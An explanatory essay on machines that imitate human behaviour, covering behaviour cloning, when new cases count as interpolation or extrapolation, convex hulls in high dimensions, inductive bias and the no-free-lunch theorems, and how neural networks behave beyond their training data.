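# Interpolation and extrapolation in machines that copy human behaviour

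## What is a machine that copies human behaviour, and what is said to limit it?

In imitation learning, engineers collect records of people doing something, such as driving, flying, playing chess or writing, and adjust a program until its output agrees with the records. The approach has a long history in robotics and self-driving cars. The large language models behind today's chatbots start out in much the same way, by learning to predict the next word of text that people wrote. The demonstrator is the person whose behaviour the program copies, and the imitator is the finished program when it is used to act or predict in that person's place.

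People train machines to copy human behaviour mostly because humans can do many things they cannot put into rules. The University of New South Wales page *Behavioural Cloning* describes the method as a way to capture "subcognitive" skills, and lists aircraft simulators, container cranes and manufacturing lines among its uses. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, point out that showing a robot how to grasp a cup is also far easier than writing down a numerical score for good grasping. Copying has also appealed to some writers on AI safety. The essay *Against mimicry* considers a "copycat", an agent that predicts what its user would do in a situation and does the same, and finds the idea more sensible than it looks but seriously flawed. Copying is also more common than its name suggests. Christiano (2016), in *How common is imitation?*, notes that image-recognition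 systems copy the people who labelled the pictures, and translation systems copy human translators.

Since the early experiments, people have suspected that these machines do well on cases like the recorded ones but fail on cases their designers did not foresee. To judge that suspicion, we need to know roughly how such a machine is made.

### From a log of actions to a model

*A Framework for Behavioural Cloning* (Bain and Sammut, 2001) describes an early example, an experiment first published in 1992 in which three people each flew a simulated aircraft 30 times along a fixed plan: take off, climb to 2,000 feet, fly out, turn back, line up with the runway and land. Whenever a pilot moved the stick or changed the thrust or flaps, the simulator logged that action with the aircraft's state (airspeed, altitude, heading and so on) from a moment earlier, to allow for human reaction time. This produced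 about 90,000 events. A standard learning program then turned each pilot's log into decision trees, which are nested if-then rules, with a separate tree for each control at each stage of the flight. One pilot's take-off rule was roughly to pull back hard on the stick once the aircraft was moving, until the nose had risen past a set angle. The researchers put the rules into the simulator as an autopilot, and it flew the plan.

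Modern imitators mostly use neural networks where this one used trees. A network has adjustable parameters, often millions or billions of numbers that govern how an input turns into an output. Training changes those numbers so as to shrink a loss, a single figure for how badly the model disagrees with the demonstrator. When the data consist of situations paired with actions, and training is ordinary supervised learning (predict the action from the situation, compare, adjust), the method is behaviour cloning. *LM-GRASP* (2026), a paper on scheduling problems, gives the usual loss in one line:

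$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\big[\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\big]$$

Here *D* is the set of records, *s* a situation, *a* the action the demonstrator took in it, and θ the model's parameters. π<sub>θ</sub>(*a* | *s*) is the probability the model gives that action in that situation, and 𝔼 is an average over the records. If the model gave the demonstrator's action a probability of 0.9, the loss for that record is about 0.1. At 0.5 the loss is about 0.7, and at 0.01 it is 4.6, so confident mistakes increase the loss most.

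The loss depends only on the probability the model gives to the choices the person actually made, and it falls as that probability rises. If a driver brakes late on three of ten identical approaches to a junction, the model with the lowest loss gives late braking a probability of 0.3, whether or not braking late is wise. Most papers call the demonstrator "the expert", but Foster and colleagues stress that their theory allows the expert to follow any policy, good or bad. The loss is averaged only over *D*, so a situation that never occurs in the records adds nothing to it, whatever the model would do in that situation.

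To find out whether a model has learned the demonstrator's habits or memorised the log, designers set some records aside before training and score the model on those. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) describes a chess imitator called Maia, which was trained on 12 million games from each of nine bands of player strength and tested on 10,000 games from each band. The tests excluded the first ten moves of each game (five by each side), because both players and models tend to have memorised openings.

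The held-out games came from the same website as the training games, with the same kinds of player and the same clocks. A high score is therefore good evidence about more games of that sort, but much weaker evidence about anything else. Testing the machine more widely requires an out-of-domain test, which uses data from a different source or design. The observed domain is the range of situations that the records came from. In the flight experiment, it was one simulator, one runway and one flight plan.

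### The dry road

Suppose somebody logs one driver's speed on one stretch of road, only on dry days and at temperatures between 5 and 25 °C. Each record pairs a temperature with a speed. A model fits the log closely, and it does equally well on some dry days that its designer held back from training.

If the temperature then drops to −5 °C and there is ice on the road, the model still predicts a speed, because its formula gives a value at −5 °C as well as at 15 °C. If the driver went slightly slower on cooler days, a straight-line model extends that trend and predicts a speed slightly below the usual one. The driver would actually drive very slowly or leave the car at home.

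Asking this model about a 15 °C day is clearly interpolation, since the log has days at 14 and 16 °C, and asking it about the ice is extrapolation. Both words need more careful definitions than temperature alone can provide. Ice also changes the road surface, and the log has no column for that because the surface never varied during recording. A designer who had thought of ice could have added the column and logged some winter driving, but nobody can do this for conditions they haven't thought of.

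The way people use skills may pose a further problem. In *Automatic construction of reactive control systems using symbolic machine learning*, Sammut (1996) observes that people exercise most skills without conscious thought, and start thinking about them when they meet an unfamiliar circumstance. If this is right, the driver on ice changes speed and also switches from habit to deliberation. A log of driving on dry days would then contain very little of the deliberation that guides driving on ice.

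### Next-word prediction has the same form

Language models also belong to this family. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) call next-token prediction a special case of behaviour cloning. The situation *s* is the text so far, and the action *a* is the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Training looks for the parameters that give the highest total log-probability to the tokens the writers used. This objective is the same as the loss above, apart from the sign and the averaging.

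A language model is a special case mainly because its world is so simple. When a driver turns the wheel, what happens next depends on physics, whereas the token a language model chooses is just added to the end of the text. In both cases the imitator's output affects its next input, so one mistake can lead to others. This problem is called compounding error.

The demonstrators also differ, with millions of writers instead of one driver, and the observed domain includes almost anything that people have written about, including winter driving. A language model therefore has records of how people say one should drive on ice, but no record of what this driver's foot does on the pedal, which matters a good deal for the kind of copying it can achieve. The equivalence also holds only for a base model, one trained purely to predict text. Developers put most commercial systems through post-training,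 further training that turns them into assistants or reasoning systems and can serve aims other than agreement with human writers.

### Playing well and playing like a person

An imitator can be judged on fidelity or on competence, and the two standards give different results more often than one might expect. Fidelity is how closely it does what the person would have done, mistakes included, while competence is how well it performs the task, whether or not a person would have done it that way.

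The traditional way to make a chess program play like a beginner is to take a strong engine and limit how many moves ahead it can look. This makes the engine beatable, and McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg tested whether it also makes the engine play like a weak human. They took 15 versions of Stockfish, a leading engine, each with a different limit, and counted how often each version chose the move that a human had actually played. The match rates ranged from 33% to 41%. The strongest version was the best predictor for players of almost every level, including fairly weak ones, even though it plays far better than they do. Limiting the engine had lowered its results to human level, but had not made its individual moves more human.

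Maia uses the same kind of network as the chess engine Leela Chess Zero, which learned by playing against itself, but Maia learned from human games. Its versions matched human moves up to 52.9% of the time, and each matched best for players near the strength of those it had learned from. Looking ahead, which is crucial to an engine's strength, lowered Maia's match rate by 5 to 10 percentage points. Maia was also better than Leela at predicting outright blunders, which a program must reproduce often to imitate beginners.

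The more recent *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) separates predicting human moves from playing strong chess even more clearly, because it uses one network design for both. Trained on human games, the design became Maia-3, which matched 57.1% of human moves on a test set where the original Maia matched 51.6%. Trained on games that an engine had played against itself, the same design added more than 100 points to Leela's playing strength and helped Leela beat Stockfish in several tournaments. *Matilda* (2026), a paper on combining engine search with models of human play, describes Maia-3 as the most accurate predictor of human moves to date.

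The best available copy matches the human move 57.1% of the time, but a mismatch is not necessarily an error. Two players of equal strength often choose different moves in the same position, and one player may do so on different days. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) criticises the match rate for penalising this natural variation. In its tests on 16 former world champions, adding look-ahead search lowered the match rate but brought the overall pattern of moves closer to the player's own. Fidelity therefore depends on whether one compares single choices or the overall pattern. In their survey of the field, *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025) similarly distinguish tasks that require the demonstrator's exact path from those that need only a similar result.

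An imitator can also err by performing better than the person it copies. The simulated autopilots flew more smoothly than their pilots because the learning program removed the inconsistent and inattentive actions in the logs. Bain and Sammut call this a "clean-up effect". It makes for a better autopilot, but a less accurate prediction of what that pilot would do. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Mimetic models* gives the example of a tutor whose model answers messages on the tutor's behalf. The tutor's reputation suffers if the model writes worse than the tutor, but if it writes better, clients notice the difference and the tutor ends up competing with the model.

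### Two claims in one

Bain and Sammut wrote that a clone "can fail entirely" in a situation outside the experience in its training data. Their clones reacted to situations without any representation of a goal. A quarter of a century later, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, still list the problem among the main challenges for robots. They note that a skill learned under one set of conditions may fail when the task, the surroundings or the robot's body changes, and that recognising a new cup does not settle how to grip it.

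The usual form of the doubt conflates a claim about mechanism with a claim about the record. The claim about mechanism is that fitting a model to recorded behaviour guarantees what the model does among the observed cases but not outside them. The dry-road model might still give the right speed for ice, by chance or because its designer built in a law of friction, but the fit to the log would not be the reason. The forum post *alignment as function fitting* gives the mathematical core of the argument, which is that infinitely many functions agree with the same data and diverge from one another beyond its range.

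The record claim is historical. It holds that, so far, machines have copied people acceptably only within narrow domains.

Either claim can be true without the other. If the mechanism claim is true but somebody records enough human behaviour to cover nearly every situation, broad copying could still succeed, and the record claim would then be false. Even if fitting carries over to new cases better than the sceptics think, the record could look narrow because nobody has yet collected suitable data or run a proper test outside a few well-studied tasks.

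Different evidence bears on each claim. One lucky answer on an icy morning is weak evidence against the mechanism claim. Stronger evidence would include both a reason, which can be checked before the model is used, to expect its agreement with the records to carry over to a specified new kind of case, and repeated success on cases of that kind that the testers chose in advance. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis report a result that might qualify, in which a model trained to copy a scheduling program went on to order jobs in problems much larger than those in its training data. However, the demonstrator was an algorithm and the large problems have the same structure as the small ones, so a defender of the claim can reply that the large problems were never outside the observed domain in the sense that matters. The claim could also fail if models with an excellent fit often went wrong on cases well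 inside that domain.

The record claim is easier to refute, since it would take only one well-documented case of an imitator meeting a standard of fidelity, fixed beforehand, over a wide range of situations in out-of-domain tests. Competence alone would not refute it. For example, a car might drive safely in every city but in a manner no human driver would recognise, or a language model might prove new theorems, and the claim could still be true.

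The critics, too, must define "narrow" and "acceptable" in advance, or they can reclassify every success after the fact. Chess shows how much room these terms leave for argument. Few positions from the middle of a game ever recur exactly, so Maia constantly encounters positions that were not in its training games, but the rules, the pieces and the website stay the same.

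## When does a new case lie between the observed ones, and when outside them?

With a single measurement, such as temperature in the dry-road log, a new case lies between the observed ones if its value is between the smallest and largest recorded (5 and 25 °C), and outside them otherwise. *To what extent should we trust AI models when they extrapolate?* (Yousefzadeh, 2022) gives an example of extrapolation in which a model recommends clinical procedures for a patient older than everyone in its training data.

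Most logs have many columns, and checking each column's range separately isn't enough. Suppose the log also gives the hour of each drive, and the driver only went out on cold mornings and warm afternoons. A warm morning has a temperature and an hour that both appear in the log, but it falls in an empty corner of a chart of temperature against hour. For similar reasons, Yousefzadeh warns that a model trained on people of all races may still extrapolate in ways related to race.

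### The convex hull

The usual way to extend the idea of a range to many columns is the convex hull, the smallest region without dents that contains all the data points. With two columns, one can picture each record as a pin in a board and the hull as the area inside a rubber band stretched around the pins. In general, a new case *x* lies in the hull of the records *x*<sub>1</sub> to *x*<sub>N</sub> if it is a weighted average of them:

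$$x = \lambda_1 x_1 + \dots + \lambda_N x_N, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0, \qquad \lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_N = 1$$

A temperature of 15 °C is half of 14 plus half of 16. Getting −5 from the two ends of the log, 5 and 25, would require 1.5 times 5 minus 0.5 times 25, and the definition doesn't allow negative weights. The warm morning is outside the hull too, because the rubber band runs diagonally across the chart and leaves out that corner.

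Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, define interpolation as a new case falling inside the convex hull of the observed cases or on its boundary, and extrapolation as a case falling anywhere else. They argue that interpolation almost never happens in data with more than about 100 dimensions (roughly, columns that vary independently).

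Laura Ruis illustrates why in a blog post with the same title as the paper. Four points at the corners of a square with sides of length 1 enclose a ninth of a larger square with sides of length 3. The corresponding cube fills 1/27 of the larger cube, and in ten dimensions the share is 1/59,049.

### How many records it would take

Balestriero and colleagues support their argument with a theorem that they credit to Bárány and Füredi (1988). Draw *N* points at random from a ball in *d* dimensions, then draw one more. In their statement of the theorem, the probability that the extra point falls in the hull of the others has the following limit as *d* grows:

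$$p(x \in \text{hull}) \to \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } N > 2^{d/2}/d \\ 0 & \text{if } N < 2^{d/2}/d \end{cases}$$

For *d* = 10 the threshold is 32/10, or about 3 points. For *d* = 100 it is about 10<sup>13</sup>, or ten trillion.

The figure of 3 is suspicious because three points make a flat triangle, which has no volume in ten dimensions, and it takes at least 11 points to enclose any. A theorem about large *d* need not hold at 10. A more basic problem is that a sample size near 2<sup>d/2</sup> is roughly where some point in the sample first becomes likely to fall inside the hull of the others. That is much easier to achieve than a hull that contains most new points, which has to fill most of the ball.

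Bonnet, Kabluchko and Turchi (2019), in *Phase transition for the volume of high-dimensional random polytopes*, worked out how many points a hull of that size needs. By their formula, *d*<sup>d/2</sup> points give a hull that fills about 61% of the ball when *d* is large. That is 100,000 points for *d* = 10 and 10<sup>100</sup> for *d* = 100. The restated theorem is therefore wrong about interpolation above the threshold. Its other half, which the argument depends on, is right and could be made much stronger.

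The number of points needed also depends on the shape of the region. *Random Volumes in d-dimensional Polytopes* (2020) notes that a number growing exponentially with *d* is enough for a cube, far fewer than the ball needs. Real records don't fill a ball or a cube evenly, and their columns tend to vary together, so direct tests on real data are more informative than either result.

### Tests on images

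Balestriero and colleagues ran such tests on three standard image collections: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR (small colour photographs) and ImageNet (larger photographs). Each pixel value counts as a dimension, so a CIFAR image has 3,072. The researchers varied the number of dimensions by cropping or shrinking the images. The share of test images inside the hull of the training images fell exponentially as the number of dimensions rose, and was negligible well before the images reached full size.

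The researchers also tested whether new images fall inside the hull when they are described by a trained network's internal activity. They used a network trained on ImageNet, which represents each image by 512 numbers. When they picked 10 of those numbers at random, 90% of the ImageNet test images were inside the hull. With 20 numbers it was 26%, and with 30 it was 1%. For handwritten digits, 14% were still inside with 30 numbers.

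Images also vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels, but Balestriero and colleagues argue that this doesn't make new images more likely to fall inside the hull of the old ones. A curve has only one dimension, yet if it bends through many, new points on it will usually fall outside the hull of the recorded points. On an arc of a circle, for example, straight lines between the recorded points form the edge of the hull, and the rest of the arc lies outside them.

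Yousefzadeh (2021), in *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets*, measured the distance from each test image to the closest weighted average of training images. Every test image in MNIST and CIFAR-10 was outside the convex hull, which is the set of all such averages. The farthest CIFAR-10 image was about 3,500 units from the hull, roughly a quarter of the hull's diameter of 13,621. For comparison, two training images were on average 4,838 units apart. When Yousefzadeh scrambled the pixels of all the images, the distances grew by orders of magnitude, so the real test images are outside the hull but fairly close to it.

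### Why the hull is a poor guide

Balestriero and colleagues conclude that working systems extrapolate all the time and that, since many of them perform very well, extrapolation is not a sign of trouble. Under their definition, the first conclusion is hard to dispute for data like these, but it gives little reason to trust a system with unfamiliar cases. Yousefzadeh and Mollick (2021), in *Extrapolation Frameworks in Cognitive Psychology Suitable for Study of Image Classification Models*, point out that radiology images also lie outside the hull of CIFAR-10, and nobody expects a model trained on CIFAR-10 to classify those. Because the hull criterion counts both the scans and the ordinary test photographs as extrapolation, it can't explain why the model gets most of the photographs right but fails on the scans.

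Balestriero and colleagues partly concede this, since they call for new geometric definitions that match performance better. Their result is a good argument against using the hull to predict failure, but much weaker evidence that systems can cope with real novelty.

A model can also fail on cases inside the hull. Yousefzadeh and Mollick replaced the CIFAR-10 test images with the nearest points on the hull, and a trained network's accuracy fell from above 90% to 33%, even though it was by definition interpolating. The replacements are blends of training photographs, and most are so vague that a person would struggle to classify them too. A hull contains every possible blend of its records, including many that no camera would produce.

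In *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) argues that the earlier studies drew the hull in the wrong space. He believes a network's internal numbers lie on a curved surface with only a few dimensions, and that one should flatten this surface before drawing the hull. To do this, he used an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into fewer numbers and then reconstructs it. He compressed a layer of 128 numbers to 8, or even 4, without reducing the classifier's accuracy. In the compressed space, almost all the test images were inside the hull.

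So the same network can be interpolating or extrapolating, depending on the coordinates one chooses. Balestriero and colleagues had already warned that compressing data can make extrapolation look like interpolation. They took the corners of a high-dimensional cube, each of which lies outside the hull of the others, and found that eight popular methods of reducing data to two dimensions all failed to preserve this property. Bonnasse-Gahot used an autoencoder, which wasn't among the eight, and checked that the classifier still worked on the reconstructed numbers. This shows that the compression kept the information the classifier needed, but not that it preserved which points were inside the hull and which were outside.

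His other result is more useful because it doesn't require deciding which hull is right. With a bottleneck of 16 numbers, about half the test images were inside the hull, so he could compare how well hull membership and distance to the nearest training image predicted errors. Distance predicted them better. Images outside the hull but near a training image were likely to be classified correctly, while images inside it but far from any training image were more error-prone. The pattern was less consistent for one combination of network and data, where the models performed poorly anyway. These networks all classified small images, so the result might not hold for a model of human behaviour.

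### Four other tests on the dry road

Alternatively, we can ask how probable the new case was, given how the records came about. Ord (2024), in *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation*, describes a case as "in distribution" if it appears to come from the process that chose the training data. The icy day fails this test because the designer recorded only dry days. The test also excludes cases that fall in gaps inside the hull. If the log had days at 5 to 10 °C and at 20 to 25 °C but none between, a 15 °C day would be inside the range but unlike anything recorded.

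Nobody can write down the probability of a case that has thousands of columns, and a model's confidence is a poor substitute. Yousefzadeh and Mollick give the example of an object-recognition model that labels a scan of a liver as a truck with 100% confidence. In experiments they review, people are less confident when they extrapolate.

Distance in the model's learned representation fits Bonnasse-Gahot's results better than the hull does, and it is graded rather than all-or-nothing. If temperature is the only input, a dry day at 4 °C is one degree from the nearest record and the icy day is ten degrees away. The test becomes less reliable if the input is a camera image of the road. The network learned its features from dry roads, where a faint shine on the asphalt never affected the driver's speed. It might therefore represent icy and dry roads almost identically, and the measured distance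 would be small because the representation leaves out the shine that the driver would react to.

A case can also be a new combination of familiar parts. Suppose the log has columns for whether it was dark and whether a child was in the car. It contains daytime drives with and without a child, and night drives without one, but no night drives with a child. A model that adds up effects might subtract 5 km/h for the dark and 5 km/h for the child, while the actual driver might slow down by 20. Twenty yes-or-no columns allow more than a million combinations, so even a large log will lack many of them. Bonnasse-Gahot cites Lake and Baroni (2018), who studied how recurrent networks handle such combinations, as part of the evidence that neural networks extrapolate poorly.

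The last test is whether the new case differs from the data along a dimension that never varied in the data. Ord calls this hyperpolation. His definition uses the affine hull, which is like the convex hull except that weights can be negative, as long as they still add up to 1. If all the data lie on one line in a plane, the convex hull is the segment between the outermost points and the affine hull is the whole line. Interpolation takes place inside the convex hull, extrapolation outside it but inside the affine hull, and hyperpolation outside both.

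If an ice column is added to the dry-road log, every entry in it is 0. A dry day at −5 °C is ordinary extrapolation, since the weights 1.5 and −0.5 give it. The icy day has a 1 in the ice column, and no weighting of zeros gives a 1, so it is hyperpolation.

Ord's simplest recipe for such cases is to assume that the new dimension makes no difference. The dry-road model does this by default, because it has no input for ice. Sometimes one can do better. Ord gives the example of the curve

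$$f(x) = \cos\sqrt{x^2 + 400}$$

which contains an oddly specific constant. The curve turns out to be a slice through a circular ripple, cos√(*x*² + *y*²), taken 20 units from its centre. The ripple has a simpler formula than the slice, so somebody who recognises it can predict the surface away from the line of data. But infinitely many other surfaces contain the same curve, and choosing the ripple depends on a preference for simplicity or on prior knowledge. For the icy road, the prior knowledge would have to cover both friction and how cautious this driver is.

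Other people's records might supply some of that knowledge. Ord notes that some systems can turn a still photograph into a short video, although a photograph contains no variation in time, because they learned from many videos how scenes usually continue. Similarly, a designer with logs from a thousand other drivers on both dry and icy roads could train a model to predict a driver's behaviour on ice from that driver's dry log. Predicting the icy day would still be hyperpolation relative to this driver's own records, but it might be interpolation relative to the whole group's. Whether a case is outside the data therefore depends partly on whose data one includes.

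### When the driver changes instead of the road

A model can also go wrong on a dry day at 15 °C, right in the middle of the log. The probability of a situation *s* and an action *a* occurring together splits into two parts:

$$p(s, a) = p(s)\, p(a \mid s)$$

Here *p*(*s*) describes which situations occur, and *p*(*a* | *s*) how the person responds to them. Distribution shift, a difference between the training data and the conditions of use, can affect either part. Winter changes *p*(*s*), which researchers usually call covariate shift. If the driver gets a speeding fine and then slows down on the same roads in the same weather, *p*(*a* | *s*) changes, which researchers often call concept shift.

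Tests of where a situation lies relative to the records can't detect concept shift, because the situation hasn't moved. For much the same reason, Yousefzadeh (2021) says one can be hopeful about predictions inside the hull provided the labels there are distributed as they were in training.

The kind of shift one sees depends on what the log records. If the log had a column for whether the driver had ever been fined, and every earlier entry was 0, the fine would appear as a new situation, and a prediction for that situation would be hyperpolation. Many apparent changes in people are probably changes in something that was not recorded.

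Unrecorded variables can also cause errors if they did vary. Ord notes that one can extend real data to an omitted variable only if that variable was constant throughout, since otherwise it may have caused the pattern that the model attributes to something else. If traffic happened to be heavier on cool days and the log doesn't record traffic, the model will learn that cold makes the driver slow. It will then be wrong about a cool day with an empty road.

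### A working definition

Machine-learning papers also use "interpolation" in an unrelated sense, in which a model interpolates if it reaches zero error on its training data. Balestriero and colleagues warn readers not to confuse the two. A curve that passes exactly through every dry-road record interpolates in this second sense even when someone uses it to predict the speed on ice, because the word describes how well the curve fits the records, not where the new case lies.

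Models of human behaviour often can't reach zero error. For the driver who brakes late at the junction three times out of ten, even the best model has an average loss of about 0.61.

From here on, a case counts as interpolation if the records include cases close to it in every factor that affects what the person does, and in how those factors combine. Otherwise it counts as extrapolation. A condition that stayed constant in the records, such as the absence of ice or of a speeding fine, becomes one of those factors once it changes, even if the log has no column for it. Extrapolation in this sense includes Ord's hyperpolation.

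The definition relies on knowledge of people, which is often incomplete, so testers will sometimes misjudge a case. As with "narrow" and "acceptable", they should decide which respects are relevant before they see the model's answers.

By this definition, giving larger problems to the model that copied a scheduling program may count as interpolation, provided the program applies the same rule at every size. The same test would be extrapolation if the model had copied a human scheduler, who might get tired or start taking shortcuts on a long list.

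## Why does a close fit to observed behaviour leave other cases open?

Suppose the dry-road log contains only five records, and the driver chose 80 km/h each time, at 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25 °C. The obvious model is a flat line at 80. Here are two others, with *t* for the temperature and *v* for the speed:

$$v(t) = 80 \pm 0.00001\,(t-5)(t-10)(t-15)(t-20)(t-25)$$

At each recorded temperature one of the brackets is zero, so both curves pass exactly through all five records. Between the records they stay within 0.12 km/h of 80, a difference no driver would notice. At −5 °C the brackets multiply to −2,250,000, so the curve with the plus sign gives 57.5 km/h and the one with the minus sign gives 102.5 km/h. At −10 °C they give about 1 and 159 km/h.

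A designer can get any speed at −5 °C by changing the multiplier, without affecting the fit. Logging more dry days doesn't remove this freedom, because each new temperature only adds another bracket.

The records don't settle the cases between them either. With a multiplier of 0.001, the curve still fits perfectly but gives 91 km/h at 7 °C. The designer can catch that error by holding back a dry day at 7 °C, but can't use any day in the log to catch an error at −5 °C.

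We trust the flat line at 7 °C because we assume that speed changes gradually with temperature. If it never changes by more than 1 km/h per degree, the driver's speed at 7 °C, two degrees from the nearest record, must be within 2 km/h of 80. This margin grows with distance from the nearest record, to 10 km/h at −5 °C and 25 km/h at −20 °C. The assumption fails when there is ice, because a driver might slow by 50 km/h within a degree or two of freezing.

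### Grue and the free lunch

In the 1950s the philosopher Nelson Goodman made a similar point with an invented word, "grue". An object is grue if somebody examines it before a certain date and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Until that date, every emerald found to be green is also grue. The two descriptions fit the observations equally well but lead to different predictions about emeralds first examined later. Expecting the pattern to continue therefore doesn't settle what colour those emeralds will be unless we also specify which pattern we mean.

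Whether "green" looks simpler than "grue" depends on the language one starts from. To an English speaker, "grue" looks more complicated because its definition mentions a date. But somebody who grew up with "grue" and its mirror image "bleen" (blue if examined before the date, otherwise green) would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before the date, otherwise bleen". A contrived-looking rule is also sometimes the right one. "The driver does 80 above freezing and 30 below it" would seem as odd as "grue" to a person who had never heard of ice.

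David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer formalised a related worry in the 1990s. On the usual reading of their no-free-lunch theorems, no learning method beats any other in average performance across all possible problems. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate this with bowls of oatmeal. A bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds, and each kind is either tasty or not. If a learner has tried six kinds, there are four possibilities for which of the other two are tasty. Whatever the learner predicts, it is right about both kinds in one case, right about only one in two cases, and wrong about both in one case, so on average it does as well as a coin toss.

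The argument gives equal weight to all four possibilities, and more generally to all 256 ways of labelling the eight kinds. Under that assumption, the first six bowls carry no information about the other two, however regular the pattern was. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) also criticises this assumption. Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite critics who describe such a world as "a uniformly random universe, in which learning is impossible", so all methods do equally badly there.

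Wolpert put the burden of proof on people who use learning algorithms to show that real-world conditions favour their preferred method. He accepted strange consequences, including that choosing the method that did worst on held-out data would have as much formal justification as choosing the one that did best. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that Wolpert must justify his own assumption too, since giving every possible situation equal weight is also a claim about the world. I think they are right, but a weaker theorem holds even without that assumption. For any method that works from data alone, there is some situation in which it does badly and another method does well.

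Every such method therefore has an inductive bias, which is whatever leads it to one of the many rules that fit the same data. Given the five dry-road records, a method limited to straight lines predicts 80 km/h at −5 °C, while a method that allows wigglier curves may predict almost anything. Both fit the records perfectly, so the prediction depends on the bias. Sterkenburg and Grünwald add that many standard methods take their bias as an explicit second input. The designer supplies the data and a set of candidate rules, and learning theory shows that the method will do about as well as the best rule in the set. The theory does not establish whether the set contains a good rule for ice, so the designer has to judge that from knowledge of drivers.

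A single bias might still suit most of the problems people care about. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue for a bias towards simplicity, where the complexity of a dataset is the length of the shortest program that produces it. Real datasets compress well, whereas almost all of the random datasets in the no-free-lunch theorem cannot be compressed. Neural networks seem to share this bias. GPT-3, an early large language model, gave much higher probability to simple number sequences than to complicated ones, and even untrained language models favoured the simple ones.

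Goldblum and colleagues also use a formula that makes clear what a good fit can guarantee. With probability at least 1 − δ,

$$R \le \hat{R} + \sqrt{\frac{K \ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

Here *R̂* is the model's error rate on *n* records, *R* is its expected error rate on new cases, and *K* is roughly the length in bits of the shortest program for the model's rule. For a rule of 1,000 bits, 100,000 records and δ = 0.05, the square root is about 0.06, so the error rate on new cases is at most six percentage points above the rate on the records. But the formula assumes that the new cases come from the same source as the records, so it covers another dry day, not the icy one. A preference for simplicity would select the flat line, which predicts 80 km/h on ice.

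### What networks do away from their data

The polynomials show what a perfect fit allows, but designers rarely use such curves, and trained networks turn out to have habits of their own. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, studied networks made of ReLUs, units that pass on positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. They proved that if one moves away from the origin (the point where all inputs are zero) in a fixed direction *v*, the network's output *f* settles into a straight line:

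$$f(tv + hv) - f(tv) \to \beta_v h \quad \text{as } t \to \infty$$

As the input moves away from the training data, each further step of size *h* eventually changes the output by the same amount, with a slope β<sub>v</sub> that depends on the direction and the training data. The proof covers only two-layer networks that are infinitely wide and train in infinitely small steps, but in experiments with ordinary networks, the outputs also became almost perfectly linear just outside the data. These networks therefore failed to extend quadratic, cosine and square-root functions beyond the data.

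If the true rule is linear, a straight line is the right extrapolation. Xu and colleagues proved that their idealised network then learns the rule everywhere, provided that it has enough data and the data extend in every direction from the origin. Errors were much larger when they held one input constant or kept some inputs to a single sign. In the dry-road log, the ice column is always zero, so the data do not extend in the direction of the ice input.

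Designers can also build the non-linear part of a task into the network. To find the shortest route through a road map, a program repeatedly adds up distances, which is linear, and picks the smallest total, which is not. If the designer builds in the step that picks the smallest, the network only has to learn the linear part. Xu and colleagues found that networks designed this way could handle larger maps than those in their training data. Such a design gives a reason, before any testing, to expect good answers outside the data, but it depends on knowing the form of the right answer, which nobody knows for how a particular driver reacts to ice.

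Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found a different pattern in networks that take images or text. As the inputs became less like the training data, the outputs moved towards a constant, which was close to the best answer the network could give without using the input. This happened across eight datasets and several kinds of network. Unfamiliar inputs seem to produce weaker signals inside the network, so the fixed numbers that it adds at each layer dominate the output.

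The two results differ partly because the researchers tested inputs outside the training data in different ways. Xu and colleagues moved inputs further and further in one direction, while Kang and colleagues mostly used a different kind of input, such as sketches for a network trained on photographs. Kang and colleagues also found exceptions, including images altered to fool a network, and say they can't yet specify exactly when the drift occurs.

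An imitator can behave predictably in an unfamiliar scene and still fail to match what a person would do. If a driver brakes in 5% of the records, the best single prediction for all scenes is a 5% chance of braking. An imitator that moves towards that prediction in an unfamiliar scene will mostly keep going, even where a person would probably slow down.

Kang and colleagues show how to choose a more cautious default. They trained networks to predict a reward of 1 for a correct label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. With ten equally common labels, a blind guess gets an average reward of −3.5, so if the answer must be the same for every input, declining is best. The networks tended to decline on unfamiliar inputs. A car could similarly hand back control in unfamiliar situations, which may be sensible, but it would no longer be predicting what the driver would do.

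### Equal scores, different models

Even the right kind of formula can leave the answer open. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, demonstrate this with a standard model of an epidemic. It has two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the number of days *D* for which a person stays infectious. Early on, infections grow at a rate of

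$$\beta - \frac{1}{D}$$

so the early data reveal only this difference. A disease with β = 1.3 that lasts one day and a disease with β = 0.4 that lasts ten days both start out growing at 0.3 per day. By the model's own equations, the first peaks with about 3% of the population infected at once and the second with about 40%. D'Amour and colleagues generated their data from the model itself, so the formula was correct by construction, and the forecasts still depended on the value of *D* from which the fitting program started its search.

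They then looked for the same problem in image recognition. They trained 50 networks on the same photographs with the same procedure, changing only the random seed, which sets details such as the network's initial numbers. The networks scored almost the same on ordinary test photographs, averaging 75.9% with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A network's score on the ordinary photographs was a poor predictor of its score on the pixelated ones.

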